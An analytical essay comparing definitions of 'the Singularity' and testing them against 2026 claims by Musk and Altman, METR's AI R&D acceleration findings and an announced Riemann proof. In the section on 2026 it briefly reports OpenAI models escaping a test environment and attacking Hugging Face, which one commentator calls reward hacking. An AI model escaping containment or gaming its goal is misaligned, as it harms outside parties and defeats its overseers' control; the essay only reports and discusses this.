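Bostrom's example of nanotechnology without superintelligence is harder to classify than it looks in the table. He and Vinge agreed that it would not be a singularity. Under Vinge's definition, the simplest reason is that this future contains no superhuman mind, but neither man gave that reason.

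Bostrom expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most things, which he apparently considered too slow to count as a Singularity. Someone else could accept his entire forecast and still call it a Singularity, because they might think that replacing most of the world's manufacturing within several years was much too fast for people to follow.

Although Bostrom had just separated speed from superintelligence, he also used speed to judge whether the opposite case, superintelligence without nanotechnology, would be a singularity. He wrote that there "might still be a singularity", because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, and he thought this especially likely if thoughts and experiences count among those features. Under the transhuman-intelligence definition, the "might" is unnecessary, because the case already includes superintelligence.

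Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would provide hardware more powerful than a brain, and that hardware could run AI programs or fast copies of outstanding human minds. If he was right, a future that satisfied only one definition would not last long. But he allowed that the software might be very hard to write and that uploading human minds might be impossible, in which case people could live with nanotechnology for a long time before anyone built a superhuman mind.

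Superhuman minds might also have little effect on the speed of human life. Nielsen had compared the relationship between superhuman AIs and people to the one between people and bacteria. Vinge agreed that superhuman AIs and people could plausibly live in the same area, since people do not really dominate bacteria. He added that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. A person who defined the Singularity by speed could look at the human economy in that future and see nothing unusual.

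Vinge had explored a future with neither accelerating technology nor greater-than-human intelligence in stories set in a region of space called the "Slow Zone". Technical progress there runs out within a few hundred years, and people remember the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams". This future has no Singularity under either definition. But someone who used the word to mean only that events had become too confusing to predict might say that the Singularity had occurred even here, just as Chislenko said it had for most people in 1998.

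The four cases also show how people with the same expectations can appear to disagree. Suppose four people all give these probabilities, invented for illustration: 30 percent for fast change with superhuman minds, 20 percent for fast change alone, 15 percent for superhuman minds alone and 35 percent for neither. One who defines the Singularity by speed will give it a 50 percent chance. Another, who defines it by greater-than-human intelligence, will say 45 percent. A third, who requires both, will say 30 percent, and a fourth, who accepts either, will say 65 percent. A survey that asked them about "the Singularity" would record a wide spread of opinion even though they all expect the same things.

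Two people could also give similar answers, such as 50 and 45 percent, while expecting very different futures. One might reach 50 percent by thinking that fast change is likely and superhuman minds are almost impossible, while the other reaches 45 by thinking the reverse.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the arguments by what people claimed would happen and why. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

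| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
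| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process |

He named Kurzweil as an advocate of Accelerating Change, Vinge of the Event Horizon, and Good and himself of the Intelligence Explosion.

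The core claims support one another, and a person could believe all of them without contradiction. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will soon improve on human intelligence. The improved minds could then design still better ones, which would speed up technology again and make the future even stranger. But Yudkowsky found it very annoying when people mixed the three schools into what he called "Singularity paste", because he thought clear thinking required distinctions.

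The strong claims are much harder to combine. Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the AI arrived in 2045 and computing power kept doubling every two years, there would be 27 more doublings by 2099, and computers would be about 134 million times as powerful as in 2045.

This forecast conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim because it keeps the old doubling time after much faster minds take over the research. Human engineers produced the two-year doubling time, and faster minds would presumably shorten it. If they could double computing power every 73 days, as in the fixed-delay version of Yudkowsky's halving series, the 27 doublings would take 5.4 years. In 2050, computers would reach the level forecast for 2099. Continuing at that pace until 2099 would produce 270 doublings,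 an increase of about 10^81, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physical limits would have ended the growth long before then, but the smooth curve does not show at what point.

The same forecast conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim, however much computing power it predicts. Anyone forecasting computing power in 2099 has to assume that the superhuman minds of the intervening decades will want more of it and will not find something better to do. Under the strong claim, nobody can predict those decisions.

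The other two strong claims also conflict, though less sharply. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to continue until it reaches physical limits is predicting that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves. Someone who believes in absolute unpredictability can't accept even that prediction. The two views are compatible if only particular decisions are unpredictable, but that is a weaker claim than absolute unpredictability.

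Yudkowsky's division is more useful than a pair of definitions for working out why someone expects a Singularity, because each school has premises that people can dispute. He rejected the inflexion point as a school because it names the moment when technological development is fastest without explaining why that moment matters or what follows from it. His division is less useful for deciding whether a Singularity has occurred, because a member of any school could consistently accept either definition.

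He also described a fourth meaning that people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. They conclude that some "crazy nerds" expect an unspecified huge event, and they dismiss the idea as a religion. He called this "Apocalyptism" and found it even more annoying than the paste, because it contains none of the three arguments.

### Refuting the wrong claim

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who took part in the 1998 debate, argued that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that such terms always exist. In an equation for growth, this is a term that opposes the growth, as friction opposes motion. Adding one to the hyperbolic equation gives, for example,

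dx/dt = kx² − mx³

where m is a small positive constant. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at x = k/m.

With k = 0.05 and a starting size of 1, x reaches infinity after 20 years in the original equation. If m is 0.0005, the resistance is almost undetectable at the start, but x no longer reaches infinity. It passes 50 after about 20.5 years and then levels off at 100.

Benford was right about the mathematics, and Vinge agreed that nothing had to become infinite. If x measured the ability of machines and began at the human level, the machines in this example would still end up a hundred times as capable as people. A resistive term therefore rules out a singularity in the strict technological-asymptote sense, but not in the transhuman-intelligence sense. Benford did not deny that a small group might advance beyond everyone else's view, but he expected most of humanity to take no part,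 which is a separate and more interesting objection.

### Borrowing evidence and dates

People also use evidence for one kind of Singularity as if it supported another. Kurzweil's charts of computing power are evidence about the speed of technological change, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will create a superhuman mind, since that also requires software. Chislenko imagined that programmers could already model a small insect's intelligence, and that computers would have a million times more memory and speed in 40 years. In his example, the result might be only "a lot of very fast insects".

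Vinge accepted that people tend to pay too much attention to whatever is growing fastest. But he thought powerful computation was plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence, and that this gave an objective reason to watch hardware in particular. This is a fair use of the evidence because he states the connection as an additional assumption, which critics can dispute.

Dates are even easier to borrow, because a year doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. In the early 1970s Chislenko's father Leonid, a theoretical biologist, drew him a graph of the evolution of complex systems, from the formation of galaxies to recent technology. The periods in which complexity doubled lay on a straight line that reached the horizontal axis at 2030. That is also the latest year in Vinge's forecast, but the two dates don't confirm each other, because Vinge's range came from comparing computers with brains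 and the graph concerned the pace of evolution. Even if the graph was accurate, it didn't show when anyone would build a superhuman mind. Chislenko later stopped believing in a single point at which development would speed up infinitely.

Eden makes a mistake of this kind in his 2016 report on the singularity controversy. He writes that von Neumann's idea coincides "in time and nature" with Turing's expectation that machines would match average human intelligence by 2050. Ulam's account of von Neumann's remark mentions no date and no thinking machines. Turing predicted in his 1950 paper that computers would do well at imitating people in conversation by around 2000. Eden also says that scientists have spent decades examining the prospect of a singularity by around 2045, but that date is Kurzweil's and rests on his own estimate of how fast machine intelligence will grow.

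### Retreating to a weaker claim

The opposite problem arises when someone makes a bold claim, meets an objection and defends a milder claim under the same name. Hanson thought Vinge had done this with his claim about how fast the change would come. Hanson pointed out that most people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years. Vinge's view was radical because he expected it within a few years. Vinge also acknowledged that the transition might be slower. Hanson said this showed Vinge to be "a reasonable person" but did not replace an argument that it would be fast.

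When Hanson and More both challenged the predicted speed of change, Vinge referred More to his reply to Bostrom. There he called Verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence and supported it mostly by analogy with past progress. This kept his definition intact but did little to support his forecast. He made a similar move when he weakened "unknowable" to "less knowable".

Giving up a claim one can't defend is reasonable, and Vinge was open about which version he was defending. He had also written in 1993 that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity, so he did not invent the narrower definition to escape criticism. But readers who notice that the Singularity survived the debate may take this as support for a sudden transformation in which everything becomes unknowable, even though the definition that survived includes neither suddenness nor unknowability.

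### Dropping the word

After reading a later magazine issue about the Singularity, Hanson still complained that opponents "rarely connect to clarify or dissect their disagreements". By his count, only Vinge had responded directly to the other contributors.

In his work on verbal disputes, Chalmers describes a test in which people stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. If they can't, the dispute was only about the word. Otherwise, they have found the real disagreement and can argue about that.

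By this test, Bostrom's question to Vinge is purely verbal. Two people might agree that superhuman AI exists, that technology is advancing extremely fast and that some events remain predictable, yet disagree about whether to call this the "Singularity". If they stopped using the word, they would have nothing left to argue about.

More and Vinge disagree only partly about what the word means. More predicted a "surge" and denied that there would be a Singularity. He rejected the assumption that everything would change "within hours or days or, at most, a few weeks" of the first superhuman intelligence. But Vinge counted a soft takeoff as a Singularity, and More did not. Because More expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, he was predicting a Singularity under Vinge's definition.

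If people stopped using the word "Singularity", they would still disagree about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something much better, and how soon the rest of the world would change. Max More expected both to be much slower than Vinge did. Measuring how quickly research speeds up with more researchers or faster computers could help settle that disagreement. Whether a surge counts as a Singularity depends on the definition, so no measurement could settle it.

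Sullivan's claim that the Singularity had already happened also involves a real disagreement with Vinge. Both could agree that firms do things no individual fully understands, but they disagreed about whether direct links between minds would add much. Sullivan expected such links to revolutionise life for individuals but to change little above the human level, where companies and markets already combine many minds. He thought the links might lower training costs and make cooperation more honest without changing the type of process. Vinge expected superhuman minds to bring a different kind of progress.

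If the replacement words are also ambiguous, they have to be replaced too. Suppose Sullivan and Vinge agree to discuss "superhuman intelligence" instead of the Singularity. Sullivan could still count a corporation as a superhuman intelligence, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes corporations. Sullivan and Vinge would then need to drop that phrase as well and ask whether some system will be able to do a particular thing, such as discover new physics without human help. A purely verbal dispute can also have practical consequences. Two people who bet on whether there will be a Singularity by 2045 need to agree on a definition first, even if they expect the same future.

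### Eden's case for agreement

Eden was more optimistic about the term than these examples suggest. He helped edit a 2013 volume of essays in which known critics answered each contributor, and he summarised what he learned in a 2016 report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He found that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of the century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity, or turning point, in human history.

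If this is right, the two definitions describe parts of a single idea, and that largely fits what the authors expect. Kurzweil predicts machines far beyond the human level as well as accelerating technology, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to bring very rapid progress. But authors can agree on a forecast and disagree about which part of it the word "Singularity" refers to. Vinge said explicitly that acceleration was only a side effect, while Hanson does not mention superintelligence in his sequence of growth modes. The disagreement matters only if part of the forecast comes true without the rest, as in a slow takeoff or a world with nanotechnology and no superintelligence.

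The agreement also depends on broad categories. Eden's "acceleration" covers intelligence (Good), computing power per dollar (Kurzweil), economic growth (Hanson), and energy rate density, or energy flow per unit of mass (the physicist Eric Chaisson). His "discontinuity" can last from a few hours to several decades. Authors who describe both features may still disagree about what is accelerating and how sudden the change will be.

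Even Eden's own definition changed. According to a footnote in the 2016 report, the 2013 version left out superintelligence because the editors thought the surrounding text implied it. The omission matters when someone borrows the definition without that text. Thorstad's formula in *Against the singularity hypothesis* follows an earlier one by Eden and colleagues and does not mention superintelligence. A sudden rise in economic growth without any superhuman mind could satisfy his formula but not the 2016 version.

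Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, but he sees no reason to consider the next step more important than earlier ones in the history of the universe. Eden treats this as a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses. But under Vinge's definition, Chaisson does expect a Singularity and just finds it less remarkable than other people do.

Eden thought a different ambiguity had caused "endless confusion". Some people use "the Singularity" to mean the creation of superintelligent machines, and others use it to mean the enhancement of human beings. He described the machine scenario as one of the greatest threats to human existence and human enhancement as humanity's "most magnificent transcendence". He cited articles in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica* that mixed up the two.

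This distinction matters for safety because preventing an uncontrolled AI requires different policies from regulating brain implants, and an argument that AI is dangerous is not an argument against curing disease. Uncontrolled AI and brain implants both fall within the transhuman-intelligence definition, so the definition alone does not show which one an author has in mind.

But the scenarios do not divide neatly into a threat and a hope. One of Vinge's reviewers warned that enhanced individuals would be a sinister elite, and Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil's merger of people with AI belongs partly to both scenarios. Eden also doesn't count how often people confuse AI with enhancement, or how often they confuse either with accelerating technology. His distinction is probably the more important one for someone worried about who will control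 the future. But it is more important for someone judging a forecast from a curve to know whether the curve is supposed to predict faster change or a greater mind. Butler had to deal with both distinctions in a short message in 2001, when he pointed out that a superintelligence need not be an AI and then returned to the rate of change.

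## What each definition says about AI in 2026

On 22 July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Altman did not say which meaning of the term he intended, and three news outlets attributed different claims to him by defining it differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported both remarks for *Fortune* and explained the term as AI that surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained it as the point where the technology can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* explained it as the point where people can no longer keep up with that improvement.

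### What Musk and Altman claimed

Musk had been saying much the same since January. In a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said that the world had entered the singularity, and he compared it to an event horizon because there was no way back (LaPresse, 2026). Later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would come no later than 2027 (The Star, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, 2026). So by the transhuman-intelligence definition, Musk thought the Singularity could still be almost two years away, although he had said the world had already entered it.

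In early February, Musk called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, according to Ma (2026) in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. His July post replied to a list of recent events. *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reproduces the list. One event, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (an 87-year-old problem in mathematics), is evidence of ability. Another, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is mainly evidence of poor control.

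Musk most clearly tied the word "Singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence in November, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes him as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model or offer specific evidence in the post. His record is another reason for caution, because he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

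A year earlier, Altman (2025) had begun *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he described humanity as close to building superintelligence, so he was not claiming that it already existed. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Vinge had used the image for a limit on prediction, but Altman went on to make predictions. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease) describes the essay as a forecast built on several feedback loops, in which AI improves research and robots build the infrastructure for more AI.

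In the essay, Altman also wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Most of the 2026 coverage left out this qualification, though Shivam's *AI singularity explained* points it out. In the July podcast, Altman again described progress as gradual, not explosive, and said that scientists had become two or three times as productive, but he gave no measurement for that figure.

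Altman's position is therefore closest to Vinge's soft takeoff, but Vinge would have waited for a superhuman mind before calling it a Singularity. Altman did write that ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", a line quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful*. But a system can be powerful because it answers millions of people at once, without being more intelligent than any of them.

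### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, replied to both men after the July podcast in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "the Singularity". He tried several definitions and found that none fitted.

Marcus first considered technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. He argued that people can still switch AI systems off, and that the Hugging Face attack happened because someone at OpenAI had started a test without the usual safeguards. He then considered a definition he attributed to Kurzweil, in which people become much smarter by merging with AI through brain interfaces, and concluded that this had not happened either. He also denied that people had lost the ability to look ahead. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus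 used a list from a bet he had made 18 months earlier, of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, existing systems could do at most two of them.

The first of these tests measures control rather than speed. Technology could change too fast for anyone to follow even if every machine had a working off switch, and people could lose control of a technology that changes slowly. Marcus's argument therefore doesn't count against the loose technological-asymptote definition. His fourth test is better because other people can check a list of tasks, although he did the count himself, before the Riemann proof was announced.

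Kurzweil might not accept the second test. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying that people have already put language into a machine and that this is a way of "expanding who we are". If using an outside machine counts as merging with it, the merger is well under way and arguably began with writing, but it has hardly started if merging requires artificial neurons connected to the brain, as in his 2024 book.

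Several people who commented on the Hugging Face attack considered whether AI had chosen its own goals or escaped human control, which neither definition of the Singularity requires. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, which had not happened. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman because he thought AI had already slipped from human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called the attack reward hacking, because the models were pursuing the test score they had been given as a goal.

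Bostrom suggested that people might pass the Singularity without noticing. A person who falls past the event horizon of a black hole sees no change at that moment, although return has become impossible. If the Singularity is a point of no return, neither Musk nor Marcus can know whether people have passed it. The comparison does not apply to the rate of progress or the ability of machines, which people can measure as they change.

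### Whether progress is accelerating

Release dates are weak evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Shivam cites a *Forbes* count in which Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next frontier model and 73 days to reach the one after. The gaps would also shrink if a company made smaller improvements and released them more often.

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, uses a more useful measure called the time horizon. This is the length of the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent completes at least half the time. It rose from about four minutes for a model from March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in just under two years, or one every three months. Two endpoints cannot show whether the doublings were getting closer together.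 If they were evenly spaced, the growth was exponential and has no asymptote. Testers also cannot reliably estimate a horizon much longer than their longest tasks, so the measure would fail just when an explosive curve became easiest to recognise.

The most direct evidence that progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

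METR estimates that the overall pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. So the evidence for a doubling is limited to tasks with clear answers and to one company, Anthropic, which supplied the data.

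The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased systems. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

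This matters because very different futures could follow a doubled pace. The table shows the pace on three possible curves, relative to the earlier period. The curves rest on two assumptions: that the pace doubled smoothly over the year to October 2026, and that equal gains on the index represent equal percentage gains in capability.

| Date | Pace stops rising | Pace doubles every year | Hyperbolic growth |
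|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |
| October 2027 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

The first curve is a faster exponential, the second is a double exponential like Kurzweil's model, and the third is hyperbolic, the only one that leads to an asymptote. An estimate as uncertain as METR's could not reliably distinguish the first two in April 2027, but it should rule out the hyperbolic curve within a year. Even a lasting doubling of the pace would be small compared with the changes in Hanson's history of growth.

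Faster growth in the AI industry's total revenue doesn't necessarily mean that any company is growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so Anthropic's rising share of the total raised the combined growth rate. For example, if one company always grows 3.5 times a year and another always grows 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times a year when the faster company has a tenth of it and 6.8 times when it has half.

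The loose form also requires the change to reach people outside these companies. World output still takes about 20 years to double, whereas in Hanson's next growth mode it would double in weeks. AI companies can multiply their sales by eight and still account for a small part of that output. Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that major employers were planning to add staff again, at least modestly, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. The report is weak evidence about what AI can do, because firms can be slow to adopt a useful technology, but it does not suggest that the economy is changing too fast to follow.

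### Where AI exceeds people and where it does not

Mathematics provides the best evidence of greater-than-human ability. In July Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it "a big day" once people had checked the result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

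Three days later, nobody had checked the Riemann proof, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). By the end of the month, Zvi treated the hypothesis as proved in *AI #196* and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts the whole argument, mathematicians can concentrate on checking whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and whether the proof assumes anything that hasn't been established. After those checks, they could be confident that the result was true even if none of them yet understood why.

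Anthropic has also published comparisons of its models with its own staff, which Shivam summarises. In a test of speeding up model-training code, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold improvement, compared with about fourfold for a skilled human. On an open-ended AI safety problem, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent. Anthropic reported both results itself, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the second.

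Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the Riemann result showed machines becoming smarter than the best human experts. He thought AI still lacked specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. In a reply to Musk quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that a supposed superintelligence still could not drive a car in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

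Whether LeCun's examples count depends on the definition. Good wrote of "intellectual activities", and driving may not be one. A machine could design better machines without being able to catch a ball. LeCun's comparison of the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the billions of hours of driving data that companies hold is harder to dismiss, because the ability to learn from little experience is surely part of intelligence. One reader answered that the teenager had also had 17 years of training. Including those years narrows the gap but does not close it, since 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep.

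Bostrom compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day, because the systems do not keep learning from their work. The systems of 2026 do not meet his standard for superintelligence, which covers practically every field. Anyone who requires superiority in only one difficult field has to explain why Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 was not the Singularity. Research mathematics is also a single field, though a far broader one than chess.

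Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. The Week quotes them as saying that "no single ladder" exists for humans and machines to climb, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

The Riemann proof is also relevant to another of Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence, close links between people and computers. Alpöge said that he had guided Claude through the argument before it began to leave him in awe. If the proof is correct and neither could have found it alone, the two are a better example of this route than anything available in 1993. But Vinge had in mind a much closer connection than a conversation, and mathematicians have always used tools to prove things they could not prove unaided.

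### Whether the feedback loop has started

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and they tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to AI. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is substantial but less than a doubling due to AI alone.

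Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and because people find such effects hard to estimate. Still, a large individual gain can be real even if the company-wide gain is small. If AI made 44 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast.

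The feedback loop has probably started if it requires only that AI helps to build better AI, but it has not if it requires a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. People at Anthropic told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Bostrom spoke of the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

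Neither reading shows whether the loop would sustain itself. In the returns model, that depends on r, the return on research, which can't be inferred from a faster pace alone. A laboratory that hands more and more work to AI will speed up during the handover even if r is below 1, and its growth rate would start to fall only afterwards. To estimate r, researchers would have to know how much further improvement each increase in research effort produced, after accounting for the extra computing power.

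METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

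Zvi drew a much stronger conclusion, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes the trend will continue as AI goes from assisting researchers to replacing them. Anthropic reported that its models still fall well short in choosing their own goals, and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Choosing what to work on could therefore become the limiting step in that process.

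### A test for each definition

Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published a history of its base models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and suggested using it as another way to track progress. This would add a second company's data to the test of acceleration, though again the company would report its own results. The definitions set few numerical thresholds, so some of those below, such as a one-year doubling time for world output, are arbitrary.

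| Definition | Measure | Reading in late 2026 | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological asymptote, strict form | How long the pace of AI progress takes to double | About one doubling in a year at Anthropic (outside analysis of company data) | Each further doubling takes about half as long as the last | The pace levels off |
| Technological asymptote, loose form | How long world output takes to double | About 20 years at the growth rates of recent decades | One year or less | More than one year |
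| Transhuman intelligence, in one field | Whether an AI beats the best humans at it | Yes in chess; in research mathematics, an announced proof by a mathematician working with Claude | Mathematicians confirm the proof and find that Claude supplied the decisive ideas | The proof fails, or the decisive ideas were human |
| Transhuman intelligence, in practically every field | One AI's results against the best humans on an agreed list of fields | Far ahead in some and behind in others; at most 2 of 10 tasks in mid-2026, by a critic's own count | The AI wins in practically all of them | The best humans still win in several |
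| Intelligence explosion, loop with human help | How much AI speeds up AI progress | About 1.7 times at Anthropic (tentative, from company data) | The speed-up keeps growing over several generations of models, without faster growth in computing power or staff | The speed-up stays constant or shrinks |
| Intelligence explosion, loop without human help | How much human work the next model needs | People direct the research and AI mostly assists (staff accounts) | An AI develops a better successor without human help, and the successor does the same | People still supply essential steps |

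## Why some writers say "intelligence explosion" instead

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is older than Vinge's use of "singularity", but for years writers treated the intelligence explosion as one version of the Singularity or one part of it. By 2014 several of the people most interested in the feedback loop were using Good's phrase instead of "singularity", partly because the meaning of "singularity" was unclear and partly because the word put people off.

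### The renaming proposals of 1998

Peter McCluskey, a commentator in Hanson's 1998 discussion, suggested replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea of a singularity usefully moved people from expecting linear change toward expecting an S-curve. But he complained that the word's mathematical associations led people "with more apocalyptic tendencies" to expect something closer to a square wave, which jumps from low to high instantly.

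Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably its implication that something becomes infinite. He liked "the transcendence" because it avoided that implication, but noted that people sometimes associate the word with religious transformation.

Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and moves away as the observer approaches. He also liked the suggestion that people could cross it at many points. On 19 September, near the end of the discussion, Vinge granted that "horizon" usefully implied continuing change. He still thought it sounded too much like earlier technological horizons, which people had adapted to with ordinary human minds.

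None of these names replaced "singularity", and none indicated what was supposed to cause the change. "Transcendence" refers to the outcome, and "horizon" to the view from outside.

### One word for several claims

Yudkowsky gradually came to distinguish the two terms in his writing. In 1998 he wrote that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity", equating the Singularity with that feedback. In 2007 he made the intelligence explosion one of his three schools of Singularity thought. *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned set of questions and answers about safe AI, followed the same scheme, listing the intelligence explosion as one of three things people might mean by "Singularity".

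By 2013 Yudkowsky was warning readers that an intelligence explosion was a different thesis from a general speedup of the economy or technology, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity'". His example was Hanson's 1998 paper on emulations, or uploaded human brains. An emulation can do a skilled worker's job, so anyone can get more skilled labour by buying more computers. In Hanson's equations, the world economy doubles in a matter of months. But he did not try to model a mind smarter than any existing human, or ask whether such a mind could invent a still smarter one.

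The economy Hanson's equations describe would be a Singularity under the loose technological-asymptote definition, but it need not involve an intelligence explosion. Someone could accept Hanson's equations and reject Good's loop, or the reverse. Calling both "the Singularity" makes it easy to miss that they need separate arguments.

The success of Kurzweil's 2005 book added to the confusion. A supporter of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, later complained that most people now took "the singularity" to mean accelerating change, and wondered how many capable people had stayed away because they thought the institute was defending Kurzweil's curves of technological progress. A friend in Britain never used the word when discussing the risks of AI, because his acquaintances considered Kurzweil's version of the idea "a bit mental". These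 are only anecdotes, but they show how the ambiguity could lose an organisation support over a claim it was not making.

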